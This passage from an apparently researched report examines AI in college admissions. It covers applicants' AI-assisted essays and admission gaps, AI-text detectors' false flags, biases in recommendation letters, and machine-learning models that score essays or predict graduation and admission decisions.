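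Naming a group in the prompt made little difference and did not make a model write like people from that group. With or without the group named, the model essays were easy to tell apart from the human ones, and the two sets resembled each other more than either resembled the applicants' writing.

These comparisons use essays written entirely by AI models, and most of those models are now old. Even the recent *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026), which draws on essays from three American institutions, used models to write whole essays with the prompt "You are an excellent college admissions essay writer." Many applicants instead ask a model for ideas, or paste in a draft and keep some of the changes. Their essays will fall somewhere between human-written and model-written essays, which makes it harder to know what an AI reader is scoring.

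### AI use and admission at one engineering school

Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, studied 81,663 applications to a highly selective American engineering school over five admissions cycles, from 2019–20 to 2023–24. ChatGPT came out only a month before the January 2023 deadline, so they treated the first four cycles as pre-ChatGPT and the last as post-ChatGPT. They used fee waivers as their measure of socioeconomic status.

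Nobody had recorded which applicants used AI, so the researchers estimated it from the text. They had GPT-4o write essays for the same Common App prompts and used these as one reference collection. Applicants' essays from before ChatGPT were the other. They then treated each new essay as a mixture of the two and looked for the value of α that best fitted its words:

P(word) = (1 − α) × P(word in human essays) + α × P(word in GPT-4o essays)

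An α of 0 means that the essay looks like the older human ones, and higher values mean that it looks more like GPT-4o's. An estimate of 0.10 measures this resemblance, although it is often read as "10% AI-generated". The average α was already between 0.03 and 0.05 before ChatGPT, when the true share of AI-generated text must have been close to zero.

In 2023–24 the mean estimate of AI use was 0.102 for fee-waived applicants and 0.080 for the others, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. About 40% of each group had an estimate of exactly zero. The difference came mainly from heavy users. Estimates were above 0.13 for 22.7% of fee-waived applicants and 18.7% of the others. Lee and colleagues suggest that fee-waived applicants may use AI in place of the tutors and essay coaches that richer families pay for.

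The admission gap between the two groups grew in the same period.

| Admissions cycles | Fee-waived applicants admitted | Other applicants admitted | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 to 2022–23 | 12.9% | 23.6% | 10.7 |
| 2023–24 | 12.3% | 26.3% | 14.0 |

"Admitted" here includes conditional offers and the waiting list, so the gap in firm offers may differ. The researchers also ran a regression on only 30,488 of the applications, adjusting for grades, test scores, demographics, type of school and honours. In this analysis, fee-waived applicants' odds of admission relative to other applicants' were 16% lower after ChatGPT than before (95% confidence interval 2% to 27%).

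In a second regression, limited to the 17,654 applications from 2023–24, higher estimated AI use was associated with lower odds of admission for both groups, but more strongly for fee-waived applicants. Fee-waived applicants with an AI-use estimate of 0.13 had predicted odds about 22% lower than similar fee-waived applicants with an estimate of zero. For other applicants, the odds were about 11% lower.

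Comparing odds can make this difference look larger than it is. A fee-waived applicant's 12% chance of admission would fall to about 9.6%, and another applicant's 26% chance would fall to about 23.8%. Both lose a little over two percentage points, though that is a much larger share of the fee-waived applicant's original chance.

These penalties also can't account for most of the growth in the gap, even if AI use caused them. Removing the penalty from an applicant with the average estimate in each group would raise the fee-waived group's admission rate from 12.3% to about 14.6% and the other group's from 26.3% to about 27.8%. That would shrink the gap by about 0.9 percentage points, compared with the 3.3 points by which it had grown.

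Lee and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change. Their before-and-after comparison assumes that the two groups' admission rates would otherwise have moved in parallel. That assumption held in 2020 and 2021 but failed in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had an effect, probably because of test-optional policies during the pandemic. The Supreme Court also ruled against race-conscious admissions in June 2023, and students were still recovering from disrupted schooling. The link between AI use and rejection within 2023–24 avoids some of these problems, but applicants who relied heavily on AI may have had weaker applications in ways the data didn't record.

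If the larger penalty for fee-waived applicants is real, vocabulary and sentence length don't explain much of it. Adding 11 such measures to the model reduced the difference between the two groups' penalties by only 7.1%. Perhaps poorer applicants, with less guidance, used AI in ways that readers noticed more easily, or readers were more suspicious of polished writing when the rest of the application suggested a modest background. Human readers made these decisions, and an AI reader might treat the same essays differently.

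In 2020, fee-waived applicants used shorter words and simpler sentences than other applicants, but by 2024 the two groups were much alike on these measures. Surface style may therefore be less closely linked to income now than the 2016 California results suggest. Among applicants with signs of AI use, those with fee waivers still wrote essays that were about 3% shorter and had a less varied vocabulary.

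### What readers do when they suspect AI

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. The programme has banned AI in applications since 2023, but in 2025 the commercial detector GPTZero classified at least one essay as mostly AI-written for 56% of applicants. The rate was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones.

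Essays improved after ChatGPT's release, especially in grammar, style and clarity, but applicants who used it were admitted less often. After adjusting for about 400 details of each application, Isley and colleagues found that each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission in the 2023 and 2024 cycles. Applicants who used AI sent an average of 2.3 such essays, for a total gap of about 3.5 points. The gap rose to about 6 points when the researchers also compared essays of similar quality. As at the engineering school, unrecorded differences between applicants could explain part of the gap.

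The programme did not use a detector, so the readers would have had to notice AI writing themselves. To test whether they could, the researchers asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each for quality and for how likely AI was to have written them. GPTZero had classified half of the essays as AI-written. The officers did better than chance, but about a third of the essays they thought more likely to be AI-written were human-written according to GPTZero.

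Officers gave essays lower quality ratings the more strongly they suspected AI, even when a language model had scored the essays as equally good. Once the analysis accounted for this suspicion, whether AI had actually written the essay had no detectable effect on the rating. Applicants whose own writing resembles AI's would presumably be marked down as much as those who used it.

Such mistakes would be more common where fewer people use AI. The officers' results imply that they suspected about 72% of the AI essays and 34% of the human ones. If 20% of the essays in a pool came from AI, about two-thirds of their suspicions would be wrong.

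An AI reader might make the opposite error. The language model that scored essay quality for Isley and colleagues gave higher marks after ChatGPT arrived because the prose was cleaner. A university that replaced its readers with such a model could unintentionally turn a penalty for using AI into an advantage.

### AI-text detectors and false accusations

Detectors look for statistical patterns in text. Many early ones relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard each word is for a language model to predict. AI-generated text tends to use predictable words, so the detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of AI. But people writing in a second language also tend to use common words and simple phrases.

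In a 2023 experiment included in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Liang and colleagues ran seven popular AI detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The detectors classified more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-written but made almost no mistakes with the American ones. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. A student could therefore make an honest essay less likely to be flagged by having AI rewrite it.

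According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection, replied that its own tool showed a significant gap only on texts under 300 words. Many university application answers are about that length, so this would not reassure every applicant. California's limit is 350 words, and the public policy programme's shortest essays were about 250. The same paper mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

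Newer evidence suggests that the risk depends mainly on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, before and after professional editing. They assumed that people had written all the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, so they treated any AI flag on those as false. The table gives five of the results.

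| Detector | Original texts falsely flagged | Edited texts falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Human editing made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to falsely flag text as AI-written, but made MAGE less likely to do so. An applicant who pays for editing can't know whether it will raise or lower the risk of a false accusation without knowing which detector the college uses. The study included no native speakers, so it can't show whether non-native writers were falsely flagged more often. The manuscripts had a median length of 950 words, longer than most application essays. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

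Isley and colleagues' results are more relevant to admissions because they come from real applications. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have affected applicants' writing, and it made no more errors with international applicants or people who had taken an English test. GPTZero gave the researchers free access, but they got similar main results with a rival detector, Pangram. So the 2023 finding doesn't hold for every detector now on sale. People who read a lot of AI text may since have begun to write more like it, but this can't be tested with essays from before 2023.

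If a detector wrongly flags only 1% of human-written essays, and 10,000 honest applicants each submit four, about 390 of them will have at least one essay flagged, assuming the errors are independent. A college that treated a flag as proof of AI use would reject these applicants for something they hadn't done, and they would probably never find out why.

Applicants often don't know the rules either. *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* (Anderson, 2026) draws on experience teaching writing to low-income applicants whose parents did not go to college. The Common App treats AI-generated content as fraud, while some colleges encourage applicants to use AI to support their ideas, and colleges rarely explain how they detect it. Some of Anderson's students have started studying how AI writes so they can avoid sounding like it. In a College Board survey that Anderson cites, private schools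 were more than twice as likely as public ones both to allow AI and to have rules for it. If private school students get more guidance on using AI, that might help explain the larger penalties at the engineering school, though nobody has tested this.

### Colleges that rely less on essays

Some universities have reduced the essay's role instead of policing how it is written. Duke still reads essays but no longer scores them, a change its dean of undergraduate admissions attributed to generative AI and admissions consultants, according to the advice site College Help Guide. In Britain, the admissions service UCAS has replaced the single personal statement with structured questions for 2026. *AI in College Admissions* (2026), a white paper from the company Pioneer Academics, counts this change among the responses to AI and coaching.

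Several American universities cut extra essays in the summer of 2026. Cornell dropped a 350-word essay question for all applicants (The Cornell Daily Sun, *Cornell Removes Universitywide Essay Question for Fall 2027 Applicants*, 2026). Georgia Tech followed the University of Georgia in dropping an additional essay and said it wanted to simplify the process (95.5 WSB, *Georgia Tech joins UGA in dropping additional application essays*, 2026). Administrators quoted in Times Higher Education said the extra essays hadn't helped much with decisions (*Some colleges drop supplemental essays for 2026–27*, 2026). AI may have contributed to these changes, but the reasons the universities gave were simplification and the essays' limited usefulness, and these cases are too few to establish a trend.

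A university that stops scoring essays no longer produces the ratings it would need to train a model to score them, and one that drops its extra questions gives any model less text to score. Giving essays less weight also shifts weight to the rest of the file, including recommendation letters, which applicants don't write themselves.

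## What recommendation letters add and whom they favour

Most applicants never see their recommendation letters, so they can't correct a mistake in one the way they can redraft a weak essay. A letter's score also partly reflects the teacher who wrote it. Two equally good students may get very different letters because one has a teacher who writes well and knows what selective colleges look for, while the other's teacher has forty more letters to finish that week.

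A recommendation letter can reflect its writer more than the applicant. Baxter and colleagues (1981) found that two letters by the same writer about different applicants agreed more than two letters by different writers about the same applicant. *Inequity and College Applications* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites this result and reports that the average American school counsellor is responsible for 385 students, well above the recommended 250. Counsellors at private schools spend about 65% more time on college advice than those at public schools, and counsellors at large public schools are the most likely to reuse text across letters.

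### Counsellors' letters on the Common App

Kim and colleagues analysed more than 600,000 counsellor letters from the 2018–19 and 2019–20 admissions cycles, all for students who had applied to at least one college that admitted 40% of applicants or fewer. Software sorted each sentence by topic, such as athletics or intellectual promise. To check it, six researchers labelled the same 100 sentences by hand. They agreed with one another only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.53, and adding the software as a seventh rater lowered the average only to 0.52. The software's topic labels are therefore about as reliable as a person's.

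The average letter had 24.5 sentences. Letters for students whose parents had no four-year degree were shorter, but most of this gap disappeared when the researchers compared students in more similar situations.

| Students compared | Sentences fewer for first-generation students | Share of average letter |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 2.4 | 9.6% |
| Similar sex, race and income | 1.1 | 4.6% |
| Also similar schools and counsellor workloads | 0.6 | 2.5% |
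| Same counsellor | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| Same counsellor, test scores in the top 5% | 0.5 | 1.8% |

So the gap comes mostly from which counsellor a student has, and much less from how one counsellor treats different students. The difference between school types was larger. Private-school letters were about 20% (roughly five sentences) longer than public-school ones after adjusting for students' demographics and income. Comparing letters by the same counsellor can't test this difference, because a counsellor normally works at only one school.

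In comparisons of letters by the same counsellor, students with fee waivers got slightly longer letters than their classmates, but with more sentences about personal qualities and fewer about academic work and activities. Julie Park, one of the researchers, called this a "crowding-out effect" in the University of Maryland's *Black, Hispanic, First-Gen Students Receive Shorter Letters of Recommendation*. Counsellors may be using the space to explain a student's circumstances, which could help the student if a human reader considers those circumstances but hurt if a model gives weight to academic praise.

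Gaps by race depended more on which students were compared. Black and Hispanic students had shorter letters than white students in most comparisons, but slightly longer ones among high scorers with the same counsellor. In that group, Black students' letters had 0.56 more sentences about personal qualities than white students' letters. Asian students' letters had more sentences about academic work and fewer about personal qualities in every comparison. Letters for girls had about half a sentence more on leadership, or 50–60% of the average for that topic, but less on science and intellectual promise.

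Kim and colleagues had no data on admission decisions, and a long letter isn't necessarily a good one. They summarise two other sources that give some evidence on how colleges rate letters. Chetty and colleagues found that at highly selective colleges, about 36% of applicants from the richest 0.1% of households got the top rating for their counsellor's letter, compared with about 30% of those from the richest 1%. In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, Asian American applicants had weaker ratings for counsellor letters than white applicants. This could partly reflect schooling, since 44% of white applicants to elite institutions came from private schools, compared with 24% of Asian American applicants.

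The shrinking gaps in the table matter for software that scores letters. An admissions officer who covers one region may learn that a particular counsellor always writes three paragraphs, and judge the letter accordingly. A model that scores each letter on its own compares it with letters from every school, so the full gap of 2.4 sentences can affect its scores. Software could instead compare each letter with others by the same counsellor. But counsellors in this sample wrote only about nine letters each, even though the sample covers many colleges, so a single college would often have too few for a useful comparison.

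### Praise, effort and field

Word choice can differ between groups even when letters are equally long. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students*, Hirtle and Kovner (2024) analysed 6,366 letters for 2,227 people finishing doctorates and applying for jobs. They counted "standout" words, such as "superb", and "grindstone" words, such as "diligent", which some researchers consider faint praise. They also recorded whether the writer recommended the candidate to a top department, as happened in 12% of letters.

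| Feature of the letter | Women compared with men | Asian candidates compared with white | Black or Hispanic candidates compared with white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No clear difference | About 9% shorter | No clear difference |
| Share of standout words | No clear difference | 8% lower | 6% lower |
| Share of grindstone words | Nearly 10% higher | About 4% higher | No clear difference |
| Recommendation to a top department | 8–15% less likely | 25–40% less likely | No clear difference |

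The gap in top recommendations for Asian candidates remained after controlling for their field, their university and the letter writer's sex and ethnicity. The gap for women shrank after controlling for who wrote the letters. Women more often had female letter writers, who were less likely to recommend anyone to a top department.

Some of these percentages describe tiny differences. The average letter had 2.4 grindstone words, so 10% more is about one extra word in every four letters. A person reading a few letters would not notice that, but a model trained on thousands could learn to use it.

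Academic field affected letter length more than race or sex did. Letters for finance candidates were more than 150 words shorter than those in other fields, while letters for Asian candidates were about 100 words shorter. A model that scores longer letters higher would therefore mark down finance candidates for a convention of their field.

*On the Use of Letters of Recommendation in Astronomy and Astrophysics* (2024) reports that studies "consistently find" that a letter's content depends on the applicant's gender and race. The direction of these differences is much less consistent. Like the New York study, *Gender Differences in Reference Letters* (Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda, 2023) found more grindstone language about women, in this case in letters for economics faculty jobs. But *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) found that women applying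 to master's programmes in computer and data science got longer, more specific and more positive letters than men. Several recent studies of medical residencies found little or no difference by sex.

Results by race also conflict. In an orthopaedic residency programme, letters for applicants of colour had more grindstone words than letters for white applicants. Akos and Kretchmar, in *Gender and Ethnic Bias in Letters of Recommendation*, found slightly fewer grindstone words in teachers' letters for Black, Latino and Indigenous applicants to a public university. A university that corrects its model for a bias found in another field could therefore make its own scores less fair.

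### Reading the same applications with and without letters

Berkeley first asked undergraduate applicants for recommendation letters in the mid-2010s, as a test. Supporters hoped the letters would reveal students who had done well in difficult circumstances, while opponents expected that these students would have nobody to write them a strong letter. *Qualitative information in undergraduate admissions* (Rothstein, 2022) used the 2016–17 pilot to study how letters affected readers' scores.

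At Berkeley, two readers each score an application as No, Possible or Yes. The second reader is usually more experienced and sees the first reader's score and comments, so the two scores aren't fully independent. The office combines the scores by rule, without a committee discussion.

In the pilot, the office invited letters mainly from borderline applicants. The first reader had scored these applicants Possible, or a statistical model had predicted that score. About 19,300 Californian applicants sent letters, which only the second reader saw. After admissions decisions were final, the university gave a random sample of about 10,000 of these applications, without the letters, to a third set of readers. These readers came from the same group as the second readers and also saw the first reader's score.

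The second reader, who saw the letters, gave the higher score to 26% of applicants, the third reader, who did not, gave the higher score to 15%, and both gave the same score to 59%. This doesn't prove that letters helped applicants, because different people gave the two scores and the third readers may have been stricter. Chance would produce 38% agreement, so kappa is about 0.34. The first and third readers, who both worked without letters, agreed on 65% of applicants, for a kappa of about 0.39, so most of the disagreement between the second and third readers would probably have happened without letters.

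For one applicant, then, the difference between the two scores is mostly noise. Across thousands of applicants, Rothstein could look for features of letters that tended to go with a higher score. The software counted common words, adjectives and words about topics such as academics, sports and grit, and it recorded each letter's length and who had written it. Rothstein then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on three-quarters of the applicants to estimate

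letter strength = P(score with letters > score without letters, given the letters' features)

The training left out applicants whom the third reader had scored Yes, since letters couldn't raise their scores. Rothstein tested the model on the remaining quarter and rescaled its output to match the actual frequencies in that quarter. A strength of 0.30 therefore means a 30% chance that the reader who saw the letters gave the higher score.

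The standard deviation of letter strength was 0.057, so letters one standard deviation stronger raised that chance by 5.7 percentage points. Longer letters and those with more academic vocabulary tended to be stronger, but whether a teacher, a counsellor or a coach wrote them mattered little. "Strong" here means only that Berkeley's readers rewarded such letters, and the measure is a rough guide even to that, explaining just 1.5% of the variation in who got a higher score with letters.

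### Weaker letters and lighter weights

Rothstein counted applicants as disadvantaged if they came from a low-income family, had parents who had not been to college, attended a high school with low test scores, or belonged to an underrepresented racial or ethnic group. Application readers could see the first three but not race, which California law bars universities from considering.

Letters for disadvantaged applicants were weaker by 2.6 percentage points, nearly half a standard deviation. The gap fell to 1.3 points among applicants with similar credentials and similar scores from the two readers who hadn't seen letters, so about half of the original gap reflected differences in the rest of the application.

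Features of the letters alone also explained 22% of the variation in who was disadvantaged. Grades, test scores and other application data explained 39.5%, and adding the letters raised this only to 40.5%. A reader with the whole file therefore learns little more about an applicant's background from the letters, but a model given only the letters can still infer a good deal about it.

Readers gave less weight to letter strength when the applicant was disadvantaged. On a scale where No is 1, Possible is 2 and Yes is 3, a letter one standard deviation stronger raised the second reader's score by about 0.03 for disadvantaged applicants and 0.09 for others. The difference is statistically significant, though not by a wide margin. The pattern was similar for admission decisions, but there it could be due to chance.

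Rothstein suggests that readers learned from letters about both the applicant's achievements and the obstacles the applicant had overcome. They rewarded both, so a disadvantaged applicant could gain from a letter that wasn't especially strong. A disadvantaged applicant with average letters for that group scored about 0.07 higher than another applicant with equally strong letters, similar credentials and similar scores without letters.

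This supports Rothstein's conclusion that letters modestly helped the average disadvantaged applicant, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Without the adjustment for letter strength, the advantage in the second reader's score was only 0.04 and could be due to chance. The advantage in admission was much larger, at 9 percentage points. Letters could affect admission only through the second reader's score, so the small difference in scores probably can't explain the whole admission advantage. How the office broke ties between applicants with the same scores may have contributed.

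### Why the companion study found a smaller gain

Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2020), in *Varying impacts of letters of recommendation on college admissions*, studied the same pilot with a different method and seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared 11,143 applicants who had sent letters with applicants who had not, weighting the second group to match the first on grades, test scores, school, family background and the first reader's score. Letters raised the chance of admission by 5 percentage points overall. The gain was 4.5 points for disadvantaged applicants and 6.2 points for the others, which would slightly widen the gap between the two groups.

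The two results mostly measure different things. Rothstein compared applicants with similar credentials, while the gains of 4.5 and 6.2 points are averages over groups with different credentials. Letters did almost nothing for applicants with less than a 5% predicted chance of admission, who made up 32% of the disadvantaged applicants who sent letters and 14% of the others. If letters added nothing for these applicants and 7 points for everyone else, whatever their background, the average gain would be 4.8 points for disadvantaged applicants and 6.0 for the others, close to the estimates.

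Among applicants with a predicted chance between 5% and 20%, the estimated gain was larger for disadvantaged applicants, while above 20% it was larger for the others. All these estimates are imprecise, and Ben-Michael and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the 4.5 from the 6.2. They also assume that applicants who sent letters didn't differ from the comparison group in some unrecorded way. They calculate that such a difference would change their conclusions only if it predicted admission about as well as the main credentials do.

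Neither analysis supports the strongest fears or hopes about letters. Before the results were available, the university limited its campuses to requesting letters from at most 15% of applicants.

### What a model could lose

Nobody has run the Berkeley experiment with an AI reader, but the results suggest how one could go wrong. Suppose a model scored everyone by the rule that Berkeley's readers applied to applicants who weren't disadvantaged. Rothstein's estimates imply that this would lower disadvantaged applicants' scores, especially for those with weak letters, even though the rule looks fair because it treats equal letters equally. On the three-point scale, disadvantaged applicants with average letters for their group would lose about 0.07 points, compared with about 0.12 for those with letters one standard deviation weaker and only about 0.01 for those with letters one standard deviation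 stronger.

These amounts are small, less than an eighth of the step from Possible to Yes, but they would still shift some borderline applicants. The estimates also come from a university that trained its readers to look for disadvantage. Using a model would not remove any such adjustment at a college whose readers don't make one.

A model could learn the adjustment from readers' scores if its training data included applicants' circumstances. Without that information, it would have to infer disadvantage from the letter, and might learn to give lower scores to letters that sound as if they come from a poor school.

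Another approach is to train a model on ratings of the letters themselves. *A Quantitative Machine Learning Approach to Evaluating Letters of Recommendation* describes about 4,000 letters for master's applicants in computer and data science, which people rated for relevance, specificity and positivity. Such ratings are easier to explain than a score difference between two readers. But a counsellor with few students can more easily write something specific about each, so this rubric could also favour applicants from private schools.

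### What letters predict

Berkeley's experiment measured what readers liked, which may differ from what predicts success. The broadest evidence on prediction is a 2014 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, who found that letters correlated positively but weakly with several measures of performance at university. Letters added some information about who would finish a degree, beyond grades and test scores. That is plausible, because finishing depends on persistence, which a teacher may have seen and a test doesn't measure.

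Letters correlated more closely with school grades and personal-statement scores than with test scores. Kuncel and colleagues also point to low agreement between letter writers, which limits how well a single letter can predict. A second letter from someone else should help more than a longer first letter.

The economics letters were more strongly linked to later careers. Candidates recommended to a top department were 16 percentage points more likely to start in a top-20 department, compared with a rate of only 5% among all candidates. They also published more in leading journals over the next three years. But employers read these letters when hiring, and a good first job makes publishing easier, so the letters may have helped cause the success they seemed to predict.

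Later careers also offer a rough test of bias. If letters understated women's ability, women should do better afterwards than men with similar letters. Instead, women published nearly 40% fewer papers in the top 100 journals, and Black and Hispanic candidates also published less than white candidates with similar letters. But journals and departments may disadvantage the same groups, so a university can't judge whether letters are fair from later success alone.

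### Structured references

In a structured reference, every writer provides the same kinds of information. Britain's UCAS replaced its free-form reference with three sections for students starting in 2024. Referees give a general statement about the school, then any extenuating circumstances, and anything else universities should know about the applicant. A school can use the same general statement for all its students, so copied text there doesn't suggest that the referee barely knows the applicant.

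This format separates context from praise, which American letters often mix. A university could give the section on circumstances to a human reader and let software summarise the rest. It could also check whether its scores rise or fall when referees report hardship, which is difficult when those details are scattered among the praise.

Kim and colleagues suggest encouraging letters of a more standard length, which would remove one advantage of private schools and save counsellors time. But a form can't give counsellors more time to get to know students. Rating scales are also limited, because some teachers call every good student exceptional and others rarely use the word. The Common App already offers counsellors scales for qualities such as maturity and leadership, but they are optional and many counsellors leave them blank.

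### Letters written with AI

Some counsellors now use AI to draft their letters. *Are High School Counselors Encouraging AI for College Applications?* (Coffey, 2025) describes counsellors who ask students to list their achievements and challenges on a "brag sheet" and then give the answers to an AI tool. Counsellors used brag sheets long before AI tools, and busy ones already copied text between letters, so a letter drafted by AI may be more personal than the one it replaces.

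AI could also narrow the gap between schools' letters, since a counsellor with 385 students can now use it to produce one as long and polished as a private school's. If readers reward length, as Berkeley's did, this might help students at crowded public schools. It might make no difference if private-school counsellors use the same tools or readers start to discount polished letters.

A letter based mainly on a brag sheet repeats the applicant's own account under the counsellor's name. Its value as evidence depends on what the counsellor adds or corrects, which is hard for either a human reader or a model to detect. If the applicant also used AI for the essay, the two documents may agree only because both started from the same list of achievements.

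The Berkeley, Common App and economics letters all predate ChatGPT, when length was a sign of effort, or at least of having time. A model trained on those letters would still rate longer letters higher, although a counsellor can now produce one with almost no extra work.

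## Testing trained models against readers and graduation records

A university can test an AI reader before using it on new applications by running it on files from past years and comparing the results with readers' scores, admission decisions or the students' later progress. A model that matches readers' scores could do their scoring, and one that matches admission decisions can predict what the committee will decide. The university needs records of later progress to check whether the applicants who scored well also did well at university.

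*Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (Lira, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) draws on both readers' ratings and graduation records. Its data cover 309,594 students who applied to college through the Common App in 2008–09. Each had written up to 150 words about an activity or a job.

### Seven qualities in 150 words

Lira and colleagues set aside 3,131 of the essays and had people mark which of seven personal qualities each one showed. Leadership, for example, counted as present if the applicant had led something, described what they did as leader or discussed why leadership matters. Five research assistants practised until they agreed closely with the researchers, after which usually only one of them coded each essay. Thirty-six admissions officers received only brief training, and two of them coded each essay.

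The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on these codes to estimate how likely a reader was to find a given quality in an essay. They trained 14 models, one for each combination of quality and reader type. The table shows how much the readers agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha) and how closely the models' scores correlated with the readers' codes.

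| Quality | Agreement among assistants | Model and assistants | Agreement among officers | Model and officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial purpose (helping others) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Leadership | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Learning | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Perseverance | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Teamwork | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
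| Goal pursuit | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The models did best on the qualities that human readers agreed on. An essay about helping others usually contains clear evidence, such as volunteering, but "having a goal and/or a plan" is so vague that two admissions officers looking for it hardly agreed at all.

On average, two officers' codes correlated with each other at 0.28, and the model's scores with the officers' codes at 0.60. Training on thousands of codes averages out most of the random error in them, so the higher correlation doesn't make the model a better judge than the officers. For the better-trained assistants, the two figures were much closer, at 0.69 between assistants and 0.74 between the model and the assistants.

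The models were about equally accurate for different groups. For example, their scores correlated with the assistants' codes at 0.74 for women and 0.73 for men. About one in ten group comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and roughly half of those favoured the disadvantaged group.

Average scores were also similar across subgroups. In the 306,463 uncoded essays, the typical subgroup gap was 0.05 or 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for test scores. The main exception in the coded essays was prosocial purpose, on which women scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than men, but human readers had also found it more often in women's essays.

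These gaps are surprisingly small, given how much the California essays revealed about income. This may be because a model trained to find leadership can ignore most of what an essay reveals about the applicant's family. But the datasets also differ. Lira and colleagues had data on parents' education and school type but not income, and 150 words about an activity leave less room for signs of class than four 350-word answers.

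In a small follow-up, *Using AI to Quantify Personal Qualities from College Applications*, DiMasi ran the models on 1,724 longer essays, of the full 650 words, mostly by applicants whose parents had not been to college. Two people coded 100 of the essays, and the models' scores correlated with their agreed codes at an average of 0.60. Scores were again only weakly related to demographics, though first-generation students scored slightly lower on leadership. All the applicants had taken courses run by one education charity, so the sample included few well-off students for comparison.

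### Predicting who graduates

About 78% of the students in Lira and colleagues' main sample graduated within six years. The usual measure of how well a score predicts such an outcome is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen graduate has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-graduate. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

Together, the seven scores predicted graduation with an AUC of 0.560 when the models were trained on the assistants' codes and 0.576 when they were trained on the officers'. Adding test scores, activities and demographics raised the AUC to 0.69. With these added, six of the seven officer-trained scores still helped predict graduation, but only slightly. For an applicant with a 78% chance of graduating, a prosocial-purpose score one standard deviation higher was associated with a chance of about 80%, and a test score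 one standard deviation higher with a chance of about 84%.

An applicant would have to be one standard deviation above average on all seven qualities to match that one step in test scores. Few applicants could do this, because readers found only about two of the seven qualities in a typical essay.

The main analysis also leaves out school grades, because most transcripts were attached files that the researchers couldn't make anonymous. When they repeated the analysis on the 43,592 applicants whose grades they had, the results supported the same conclusions. So the essay scores add some information to grades and tests, but too little to decide much about any one applicant.

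In the 3,131 coded essays, the officers' judgements predicted graduation with an AUC of 0.587, compared with 0.603 for the models trained on those judgements, a difference that could be chance. The officers' codes were much less consistent than the assistants', but models trained on the officers' codes predicted graduation slightly better than models trained on the assistants'. More consistent scoring didn't mean better prediction for the Dutch personal statements either.

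Lira and colleagues also trained a model to predict graduation directly from the text, without the seven qualities. Its AUC was 0.626, and its better predictions might make it attractive to a university. A model trained on graduation can improve its predictions by picking up signs that an applicant's parents went to college. In this sample, having two college-educated parents raised the odds of graduating by a third, even after adjusting for test scores. Applicants would also find it hard to challenge a score when nobody can say what it measures.

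### Essays written for the model

These essays are more than a decade older than ChatGPT, so the study couldn't test how well the scores work when applicants use AI. Lira and colleagues warned that applicants might use such tools to give admissions officers and algorithms what they were looking for, and that richer applicants would be better placed to do so. The models are also easy to fool, and the sentence "I donated heroin to the children's shelter" gets an extremely high score for prosocial purpose. Lira and colleagues advised using the scores to support human judgement, not to replace it.

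In a newer study of a public policy programme, Isley and colleagues had a language model grade essays on seven dimensions, including grammar, voice and leadership, then weighted the grades to match five admissions officers' ratings as closely as possible. The combined score correlated with the officers' ratings at 0.70, which is good for this field. But the officers penalised suspected AI writing more than the model did, so a model whose scores matched readers' ratings in 2020 may match them less closely now, even if the model hasn't changed.

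### Predicting one university's decisions

In *Augmenting Holistic Review in University Admission using Natural Language Processing* (2023), Lee, Thymes and colleagues used models trained on a selective American university's admissions decisions to find out how much those decisions depended on sex and race, and whether essays and letters could supply the same information. They studied 14,915 applications from 2022–23, the last cycle before the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions. The university accepted about 7% of applicants that year.

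The researchers turned the application form into 303 features, 13 of which concerned sex, gender or race. They represented the texts by word counts and by 20 topics for each type of document. They trained ten models on different combinations of these data, using 80% of the applications, and tested them on the rest. They also looked at the tenth of applicants each model ranked highest. The last two columns of the table describe this top tenth for the models that did not use sex and race.

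| Material | AUC with sex and race | AUC without | Women in top tenth | Underrepresented minorities in top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 0.884 | 0.809 | 45.8% | 16.1% |
| Form and personal essay | 0.887 | 0.804 | 41.8% | 16.7% |
| Form and extra essays | 0.887 | 0.829 | 41.5% | 20.7% |
| Form and letters | 0.884 | 0.796 | 57.5% | 14.7% |
| Form and all texts | 0.892 | 0.821 | 48.1% | 21.4% |

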